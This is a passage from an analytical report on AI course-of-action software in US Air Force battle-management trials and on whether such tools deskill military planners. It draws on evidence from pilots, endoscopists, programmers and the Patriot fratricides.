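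DASH 3 followed in September, again with six companies and a military team. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the software had to build whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. Ohlund explained that a machine could work out several approach routes for a bomber attack, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming.

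The results now quoted most often come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

### How far to trust 97% against 48%

Ohlund described the machine's recommendations as "up to 90% faster", but the published drop from 19 minutes to one minute is a time saving of about 95%.

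The machine's one-minute time also leaves out the time a person needs to read the plan. An officer who has spent 19 minutes building a plan already knows its weak points. If checking the machine's plan properly takes five minutes, the saving drops from 18 minutes to 13, which is still a large gain when a launcher might drive off at any moment.

The quality scores compare the best of several tools with the typical human result. Henley does not give scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Among the other caveats Ohlund gave Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, was that the company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could use, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. An armed service could prepare its material the same way before a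 real operation, but during a fight new information may arrive in any format, and someone would have to convert it quickly.

The organisers had also deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems drew on ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and they had an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they normally use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of the documents.

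So the 48% is a poor guide to how an experienced crew does its usual work, though it may be a fair guide to how crews would do in the war the Air Force is preparing for. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that a reconnaissance plane is the first thing that comes to mind when a target needs watching, even though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Every battle manager would need that knowledge in a force that mixes all the services' units, as Mosaic warfare proposes. The Air Force could respond with software, more training or both, but DASH 3 tested only the software.

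The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, closing an airfield or delaying a flight. The tools had mishandled cloud in DASH 2, and plans may score better in a simulation where cloud appears only when someone announces it. However, Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, so the summer's complaint about them does not apply to the autumn results.

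First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part from an airborne control squadron, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. Nguyen called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good foundations that still needed work. This is compatible with the 97% score, because a viable plan, meaning one that would work, can still send a tanker somewhere an experienced officer would not. Nguyen may also have been using one of the weaker tools. The operators treated the output as a draft, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

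### Linking the tools together

A plan for the launcher needs all three decisions in order, but the 2025 trials tested them one at a time. In May 2026 the Air Force combined them in a trial called MASH. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools, so that one could propose jamming a radar, another could rank the jammers, and a third could add the tanker and the timing.

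Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tools the team finished five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This figure is more useful than the software's own speed because it includes the time people spent. But it comes from one officer, and the team's week of practice may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and gave no figure for how many plans were viable (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

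Each tool's accuracy matters more when tools work in a chain. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated and go unchecked between steps, the final plan is right only about 73% of the time. A battle manager who checks the choice of target before the software picks a weapon could catch some of these errors, but would slow the process.

The July 2026 sprint turned to keeping forces supplied and in position. The tools had to find gaps in coverage, weigh trade-offs and assess the enemy's possible counter-moves, according to G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). A member of the Space Force led the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a laboratory scientist who said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention, but it gives no results for speed or accuracy. The most detailed public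 scores therefore still come from 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

### Changes that come from the aircraft

Air battle managers are commissioned officers who work in crews with enlisted airmen such as Carranza and Mucheberger. For many years they have learned the basics at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida before training on a particular aircraft or ground system. Nguyen's squadron flies the E-3, an old Boeing airliner design with a rotating radar dome on top. Mohan and Carranza came from an air control squadron, which does similar work from the ground.

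The E-3 is wearing out, and the Air Force chose Boeing's newer E-7 Wedgetail to replace it. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to cancel the E-7, citing its cost, its delays and the risk that an enemy would shoot it down. A year later the House backed $1.55 billion to revive it (Scanlon, 2026, *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*). NATO picked a Saab aircraft over the E-7 in July, and an analyst said the Pentagon's wavering had contributed (Novelly, 2026, *NATO snubs Boeing, picks Saab to build alliance’s next radar plane*). In August the Air Force began looking for companies to build E-7 training devices (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*). A lieutenant considering a career as a battle manager could reasonably wonder which aircraft they would serve on, if any.

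Large radar aircraft are few, expensive and easy to detect, and missiles now reach further. In *Eyes Above the Battlespace*, Renwick (2026) expects airborne radar to move from a few large, dedicated aircraft to dispersed and perhaps uncrewed systems. That shift would eliminate many battle managers' jobs aboard aircraft even without AI planning software.

Decisions about aircraft mostly determine where battle managers work, how many positions there are and how much danger they face, while software changes the work itself. If the Air Force dropped the E-7 and never adopted the DASH tools, battle managers would move to ground centres and match weapons to targets by hand, over a data link. If it adopted both, they would stay in the air and spend more time judging a machine's suggestions. A fall in the number of battle managers over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had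 replaced them.

Moving the work to the ground and giving it to software both become easier once the work is data on a network. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), an official discussing the Transformational Model described the information that each decision needs as "platform agnostic", so it should not matter whether the decision-maker is in an aircraft or a tent. But if jamming cuts the network, a ground crew that depends on distant sensors may see nothing, with or without AI, while a crew that carries its own radar can still see something.

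### Supervisor of software

The Air Force's officers mostly describe the job as supervision. In *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted, ranked and sequenced, and makes some final decisions. In the same interview, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, said that a human would always make the final decision.

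The demands of this job depend on how the Air Force uses the time it saves. Sochia reported a rate of five or six taskings an hour, which leaves at least ten minutes for each, enough to read a plan and ask why it sends the tanker north. The DASH 2 tools could produce a hundred options a minute. If commanders came to expect anything like that pace, the supervisor would have almost no time to check each plan before approving it.

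If a crew can do five times the work, the Air Force could run the same fight with a fifth of the crews, or keep all its crews and fight an enemy with five times as many targets. The officers behind the trials talk mainly about the second option. Finney expects a war with a major power to produce far more targets and data than crews can process now.

At 97% viability, about one plan in 33 is bad. Someone who has just approved 32 good plans is poorly prepared to spot the bad one. This problem is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Crews of the Patriot air defence missile have supervised automated weapons for decades, so their record is relevant to any plan to turn battle managers into supervisors.

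### Specialist in exceptions

In another version of the job, the software handles routine matches on its own and passes unusual ones to a person. This is attractive because people would concentrate on the cases where they add something. Zall hopes that AI will do most of the computing and give people more time for moral questions and creative solutions. That could lead to this version of the job as easily as to one in which people supervise the software.

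The problems in DASH 3 were exceptions by Air Force standards, yet the best tool handled them far better than the people did, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to call in a human. Missing, garbled or wrong data are better reasons. In DASH 2, for example, tools left the cloud out of their calculations or failed to recognise a message. These cases are also the hardest for software to pass on, because a tool that has left out the cloud will not flag the problem, and a person or another system would have to notice it.

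Exceptions also tend to arrive together. Suppose an ordinary hour brings 60 taskings, and two specialists can easily handle the three that need a person. Then the enemy jams a satellite link, the position data for half the force become unreliable, and 30 taskings need a person at once. The Air Force would have to keep enough specialists for the bad hour and give them other work the rest of the time. That work could sensibly include handling routine matches by hand, which would keep them in practice.

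### Kendall's case for letting the AI do it

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argued at a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the armed services should "let the AI do it". That argument could lead to abolishing the battle manager's job. Machines don't get frightened or tired as people do. Kendall gave the example of a rifle range where a soldier must decide whether to shoot at each pop-up target, and thought it easy to imagine AI doing that perfectly. He had also flown in an F-16 that AI controlled in a mock dogfight, and judged the AI at least as good as the best pilots, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026).

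If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a battle manager, insisting on a human in the job means accepting more mistakes, some of which kill civilians or friendly troops. Anyone who wants to keep battle managers for the sake of human judgment has to take those additional mistakes into account.

Kendall attached conditions and did not propose abolishing battle managers. The service must be confident that the machine is better, test that it does exactly what its designers intended, and give operators plenty of practice with it. The machine also has to beat people at their best. DASH 3 did not meet this last condition because its human operators were working on unfamiliar problems with stand-in data. A trial that met it would have an experienced crew use its own equipment in a kind of fight it had trained for, and would compare the crew's plans with those from software that had not been specially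 prepared for the trial.

Kendall's examples are also easier to score than a battle manager's work. On the range, each target is either one to shoot or one to leave, and in a dogfight, one aircraft gets behind the other. A battle manager who sends the only available jammer to help with the launcher leaves another strike without cover. Whether that was right depends on how much the commander values each and on what the enemy does next. Software can rank the options once somebody has set those values. In Clark and colleagues' scheme, the commander sets them through the task order, so the battle manager's job could be eliminated and a person would still choose the aims.

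Authority might be less of an obstacle to abolishing the battle manager's job than it seems. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation and can only package the options for a general. Ohlund wants computers to do that packaging, and good software could send the options straight to the general. Today's tools cover too little of the work for this. Generating courses of action is one of the 13 decisions, and coordinating the people involved is another.

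Kendall suggested using intensive simulation to check whether operators' interventions are necessary. The Air Force could use the same method to choose between versions of the job. It would log every change a battle manager made to a machine's plan, then simulate both the original and changed plans. If the changes usually improved the plan, the case for a supervisor would be strong. If they helped only in certain conditions, such as when the data were poor, the service would want specialists who could recognise those conditions. If they made plans worse across the board, even when the best officers made them, Kendall's argument would apply to much of battle management. The results would be convincing only if the simulation included realistic weather and broken communications links.

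Even if the machine clearly outperformed battle managers, the question of whom to hold responsible for how an AI performs would remain. Kendall raised it while still in office, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. A general can ask the battle manager who worked on the launcher plan why it leaves the other strike uncovered. Without battle managers, the general would have to work that out alone or approve the plan without knowing.

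## Deskilling: what it means and what has been measured

Deskilling is the loss of human skill in a task, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine now does the task. Officers who can spot one bad plan among 32 good ones learned to do so largely by making plans, and critics of machine-controlled force tasking fear that this ability will fade once software makes the plans. The term covers several different changes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

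### Decay, failure to learn and replacement

Suppose a major builds air attack plans by hand for three years, then spends three more approving plans that software built. When the network fails, the major has to match tankers to strike aircraft unaided, and sends Navy fighters, which refuel by pushing a probe into a trailing basket, to a tanker that carries only the rigid boom Air Force jets use. Three years earlier, the major would have noticed the mismatch immediately. The skill has decayed, and a researcher could measure the decay by testing the same officer before and after the years spent approving software's plans.

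A lieutenant who joined after the software was introduced might make the same mistake as an officer whose planning skills have declined, but because the lieutenant never learned to build a plan. Testing the lieutenant twice would show no decline, so a researcher would have to compare officers who trained with the software against officers who trained without it.

Replacement is a separate case, in which a person loses one skill and gains another. For example, a supply captain might forget how to calculate a brigade's fuel use by hand but become good at noticing when a battalion's report is out of date. Whether the brigade is worse off depends on which skill it needs more, and a test of fuel arithmetic alone would measure only the loss.

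Writers often mix these meanings. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional development, warns of "intellectual atrophy", which is decay, but also describes skill shifting "from thinking to supervising outputs", which is replacement. The distinction affects when an army would notice a problem. Decay could show up within months of the software's arrival, while failure to learn could stay hidden for a decade, until the officers who had learned by hand moved on and the lieutenants took their places.

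### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation can make human skill more important and harder to keep. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

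An operator who takes over from an automated system needs knowledge that the automation gives them little chance to use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results. They mostly don't retain classroom theory without practice. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong with the plant, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

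The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone who steps in suddenly has no time for that. This lack of current knowledge is easy to mistake for deskilling. An expert planner who missed Tuesday's argument about the road to the river crossing would struggle to change the plan on Thursday, and general practice would not supply the missing knowledge.

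Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has little basis for overruling it. Bainbridge thought people could judge only in a general way whether the computer's decisions were acceptable.

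Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the work by hand, so the system benefits from skills that later operators can't be expected to have. The section chiefs who caught the AI's wrong unit names at Fort Polk belonged to that first generation, so a trial that succeeds with them may be weak evidence of how well the same tools would work in ten years. Bainbridge also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

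Bainbridge drew on earlier studies but did not measure how much skill people lose through automation, or how fast they lose it. Researchers have since tried to measure both in several professions.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

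*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes an experiment in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach manually, using raw instrument data. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

The two studies disagree about how well pilots retain hand control, and the one with the larger, randomly chosen sample deserves more weight. Both compared pilots who had practised more with pilots who had practised less. Neither followed pilots from before they began using automation, so the studies can't show how much any one pilot had lost. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in ways other than practice, such as age.

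The part of flying closest to military planning is the mental work, which Casner and colleagues found weakest. Planning has no equivalent of holding an aircraft steady. An operations officer whose screen fails has to work out where six battalions are, just as a pilot who loses the map display has to work out where the aircraft is.

### Endoscopists

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI can now draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

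*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those in the three months after.

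In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian team (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team counted polyps of at least five millimetres as a stand-in for adenomas, because these polyps can be counted without waiting for laboratory results.

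*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 unaided examinations each did after qualifying.

| Study | Doctors | Unaided detection without earlier AI use | Unaided detection after AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, very experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
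| Pedersen and colleagues | 6, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 3 in each group, newly trained | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The drop of six percentage points in the Polish study means the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer of their unaided examinations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, but its size is quite uncertain. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. If AI did deskill them in three months, there would be reason to worry about a captain with only two years on a staff.

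There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself.

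The results with the AI switched on also suggest that something besides unaided skill had changed, perhaps the patients or the pace of work. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but randomised trials generally find that this kind of AI raises detection, so one would expect a clear rise. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they couldn't adjust for how rushed the doctors were.

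Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill and used less of it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the machine's help become less motivated and focused without it. Osmani also wondered whether the doctors had simply changed their habits. Patients are no better off either way, but the difference matters to a commander who has just lost the network, because telling the staff that no machine is checking their work might break a habit but would not bring back a lost skill.

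Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection in either group after the AI was removed. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, roughly as expected if the AI had no lasting effect. The researchers suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the trial could have missed a modest loss. The last phase came about two years into the trial, by which time the less experienced doctors would probably have improved anyway, and this might have hidden some harm. Two of them did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase.

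The Polish conditions are more relevant to a headquarters, because a staff under attack is likely to have its software one day and lose it the next, and it won't get months of working without AI to recover its skills.

Contrary to the usual fear, the doctors in Orzeszko and colleagues' study who trained with AI did better unaided than those who trained without it, perhaps because months of seeing boxes on the screen had taught them where to look and to look slowly. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see (12.5% of examinations against 7.1%). The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training, so one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. The result is still evidence that a tool can teach skills as well as replace them, and anyone who claims that learning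 with AI generally produces worse professionals has to explain it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the medical evidence in October and found direct evidence on unaided skill only in the Polish study, which it rated as an early signal. The Norwegian trial had come out in June. Together, the two studies provide weaker evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors than headlines about the Polish study suggested.

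### Programmers

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI help from the habits of the people who choose it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran one with 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with a programming library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. All the developers then took a quiz on the library without AI.

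The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a typical developer who worked without AI would have outscored about three-quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

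The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Staff officers have a similar experience when a fuel timetable won't work and they have to find out which convoy is causing the problem.

Shen and Tamkin also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who handed all the coding to the AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%, well above the average of the group without AI. Each of these averages comes from a handful of people, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked good questions may already have been more curious or more able.

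The experiment measures failure to learn, since nobody knew the library beforehand. More than half the developers had at least seven years' experience, so even experienced people can fail to pick up a new part of their job. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month at work.

Two other studies from 2026 also suggest that the way people use AI affects their skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles. They could ask AI for help between two tests, but not during them. Those who asked for help did worse on the final test, and people asked more often when help cost them less. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so this is less convincing evidence than if help had been randomly assigned.

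*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern of practice that suggested AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. Elite contests forbid AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work and differ greatly in what they could do alone, which is a problem for any military service that promotes officers on the quality of their staff work.

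### Patriot

The closest military case is Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software tracks and classifies objects and can recommend an engagement or carry one out by itself while a small crew supervises.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

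John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of these accidents for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He found that crews trusted the automation too readily. Their training drilled them in set routines, which suited ordinary engagements, but gave them little practice in judging when the software might be wrong. Hawley concluded that automation raised the expertise operators needed, because they now had to understand both the air battle and how the software could misread it. The Army had tended to treat automation as a reason to let less experienced people run the system, and its training had not kept up with the expertise the job now required.

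Bainbridge predicted this twenty years earlier, but it is mainly a case of failure to learn. It happened because the Army had never given the crews enough practice at doubting the machine, not because they had grown rusty at telling aircraft from missiles by hand. An armed service could make the same mistake with planning software if it sees that a captain can now produce a brigade plan and concludes that the job needs only a captain's training.

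The accidents don't show how much of the fault lay with training, because better-trained people might also have fired. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications that would have given it a wider view. The software's classifications were wrong, and the crew had about a minute to act.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's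 health was at stake, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to practice. The results support Hawley's call for more expertise but suggest that expertise alone won't solve the problem.

### From pilots and doctors to planners

None of these studies tested people who plan military operations. The DASH trials compared crews with software but didn't test how well the crews could work without it months later, and the captains at Fort Polk described a single exercise. No published study appears to have tested military planners unaided both before and after a period of using AI.

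The Pentagon may not be collecting the data either. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official suggested the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason.

Usage figures are not enough to measure deskilling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes between the skills people already have and use, and the skills newcomers are forming. Records of AI use reveal much more about existing skills. Maven's 100,000 users could all be producing better work this year while their successors learn less, and the number of log-ins would be the same. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

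The case for deskilling among planners therefore rests on an analogy, and parts of the analogy are stronger than others.

The concern about deskilling assumes that planning skills fade without practice. Evidence from pilots supports this, since their thinking suffered more than their instrument scanning. But a planner can look up much of what a pilot flying in cloud has to remember. An officer who forgets the order of the seven planning steps can open the manual. Forgetting how long a column of trucks actually takes to cross a bridge in the dark is worse, because some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and can't fully put it into words or data.

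Deskilling also assumes that planners have a well-practised skill to lose. The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, while the brigade at Fort Polk produced three orders in a large exercise, and many staff officers move to another job after a year or two. If the complaint that staffs hand their commanders raw data is fair, some planners can't have had much skill to lose. In Poland, detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, in one case by 12 percentage points from nearly 40%. Budzyń and colleagues warn that unusually high figures tend to fall back anyway.

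So skill decay is probably a minor problem for most staff officers. Failure to learn is a bigger one, because officers who get only a few chances to plan lose a large part of their education if software does the planning half the time. Battle managers are more like the endoscopists, because they pair aircraft with targets over and over. A crew that stopped doing so might well lose some speed and accuracy.

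The analogy is weakest on feedback. A programmer sees an error message within seconds and an endoscopist gets a laboratory report, but a planner may never find out whether a plan was sound. Most plans never lead to an operation, and when one does, the enemy and the weather affect the result as much as the plan does. Nobody tries the courses of action that the commander rejected. Planning by hand may therefore teach less than its defenders believe, in which case staffs would lose less skill by handing it to software.

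Software might even teach planners more, because a simulation could show an officer within minutes what would probably have happened on the rejected route, much as the boxes on the screen showed the trainees in Orzeszko and colleagues' study what they had missed. But the simulation could be wrong, and the officer would then learn its mistakes. The trainee endoscopists had supervisors and pathologists to correct them, while in peacetime a planner has little besides exercises and other simulations.

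Whether software removes the useful practice depends on how a headquarters uses it. In Clark and colleagues' wargames, it removed that practice completely, while the brigade at Fort Polk kept developing courses of action by hand. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that the brigade's arrangement would preserve more learning. But war would push staffs to delegate more. The former official told Defense One that every conflict brings growing pressure to find more targets, and people in a hurry tend to delegate. Shen and Tamkin had also told their developers to work as fast as they could.

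In a *Foreign Affairs* essay on how AI could hollow out the US military, Probasco looks particularly at the Pentagon's effort to build increasingly capable AI into both training and operations, according to CSET. The term "hollow out" suits a failure to learn, because a headquarters could keep its posts, ranks and approval procedures while fewer and fewer of its staff could do the work unaided, and in peacetime nobody might notice.

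Officers who hand their early planning to software will probably learn less about planning than officers who do it themselves. The programming experiment and the Patriot case both support this. The colonoscopy training study is a counterexample, though a small one. The size of any loss is unknown.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

A supporter of machine-controlled force tasking can accept all this and still ask why it matters, since people lose skills whenever technology changes and usually nobody wants them back.

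Kahn (2025) describes F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick while the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. A pilot who tried to help would make a crash more likely, and the flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. A pilot who has never made a catapult launch by hand has therefore lost nothing of value. This example doesn't justify trusting every machine, and Kahn also warns that people over-rely on automation.

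Many staff skills could also be lost with little harm, such as putting an order into the required format. Denzel, the Marine planner in Japan, writes that AI is spreading through planning staffs because it reduces routine mental work, and that people credit it with "raising the floor" by making adequate products easier to produce. If existing staffs are often mediocre, that improvement could outweigh the loss of skills.

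A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a practised staff produces a sound plan 60% of the time by hand, a staff that depends on software does so 45% of the time without it, and either staff does so 80% of the time with it. If the software is unavailable a tenth of the time, the dependent staff averages 76.5%, well above the 60% of a practised staff that never uses software. A practised staff that also had the software would average 78%, so deskilling lowers the average by only 1.5 points. The dependent staff would do worse than the one working by hand only if the software were unavailable more than half the time.

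But an average gives every hour equal weight, and an enemy would choose when to attack. If the networks came under attack at the start of a war, as Jensen and Strohmeyer expect, the tenth of the time without software could fall in the opening days, when a bad plan might lose most of a force. The 15-point gap on those days would matter much more than the gain during a year of routine planning.

The calculation is also valid only if the staff's skill doesn't matter while the software is running. That is true of the catapult, because the task is narrow, lasts a few seconds and is much the same every time, and the pilot isn't expected to correct the computer. But in machine-controlled force tasking the commander still has to judge each plan, and that check is useful only if some of the skill is kept, even if the machine never breaks down.

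Shen and Tamkin faced the same question when they designed their quiz. They left out code writing, because AI can easily fix a programmer's syntax, and tested the skills people need to supervise AI: reading code, understanding its concepts and finding errors. The AI group still scored much lower, and the biggest gap was in finding errors.

For planners, the equivalent of syntax might be the format of an order or the arithmetic of a fuel table, while debugging is like noticing that a tidy timetable will delay both the convoy and the bridge. Nobody has yet shown whether an officer can learn to spot such problems without first doing the arithmetic for some years.

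## What a commander must know to judge a machine's plan, or to do without it

An officer who notices that a tidy timetable will jam the bridge often can't say how they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to explain how. If commanders need tacit knowledge to judge a plan, no manual will teach them everything they need, and engineers can't simply write that knowledge into a control system.

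### How experts recognise what to do

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide well without time to weigh alternatives. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander who reaches a burning house recognises the kind of fire, thinks of an action that suits it, and imagines carrying it out. If the imagined action works, the crew goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and turns to another option only if the adjustment fails.

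Klein called this a recognition-primed decision and described it in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein et al., 1993). Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and control. The Army's seven planning steps, by contrast, require a staff to develop several courses of action and compare them. Schmitt and Klein drew on exercises at Army, Marine and naval command posts for *A Recognitional Planning Model*. They concluded that skilled planners usually ignore the formal procedures because these are slow, but that inexperienced staff need some procedure to follow.

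In Klein's model, an expert judges a plan while making it, by imagining how the action would unfold. A control system could supply the plan, but the commander would still have to imagine carrying it out and look for where it might fail. The model does not settle whether people can learn to judge plans well if a machine always makes them.

Some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers identified a range of signs by asking them about particular babies. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the list to teach new nurses. Armed services could interview experienced planners in the same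 way and build some of the results into software, which may reduce the amount that only people know.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Klein, spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein studied experts who got things right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns that a person could learn and the person has practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

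They warn that confidence is a poor guide. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

Kahneman and Klein place warfare alongside poker as an activity that is very uncertain but still has patterns to learn, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. This description fits some of a commander's work but overstates how much patterns can teach about the rest. A column of trucks crossing a narrow bridge in the dark behaves much the same from one night to the next, but an enemy general's intentions are far less regular, and the general has good reason to disguise them. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence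 analysts.

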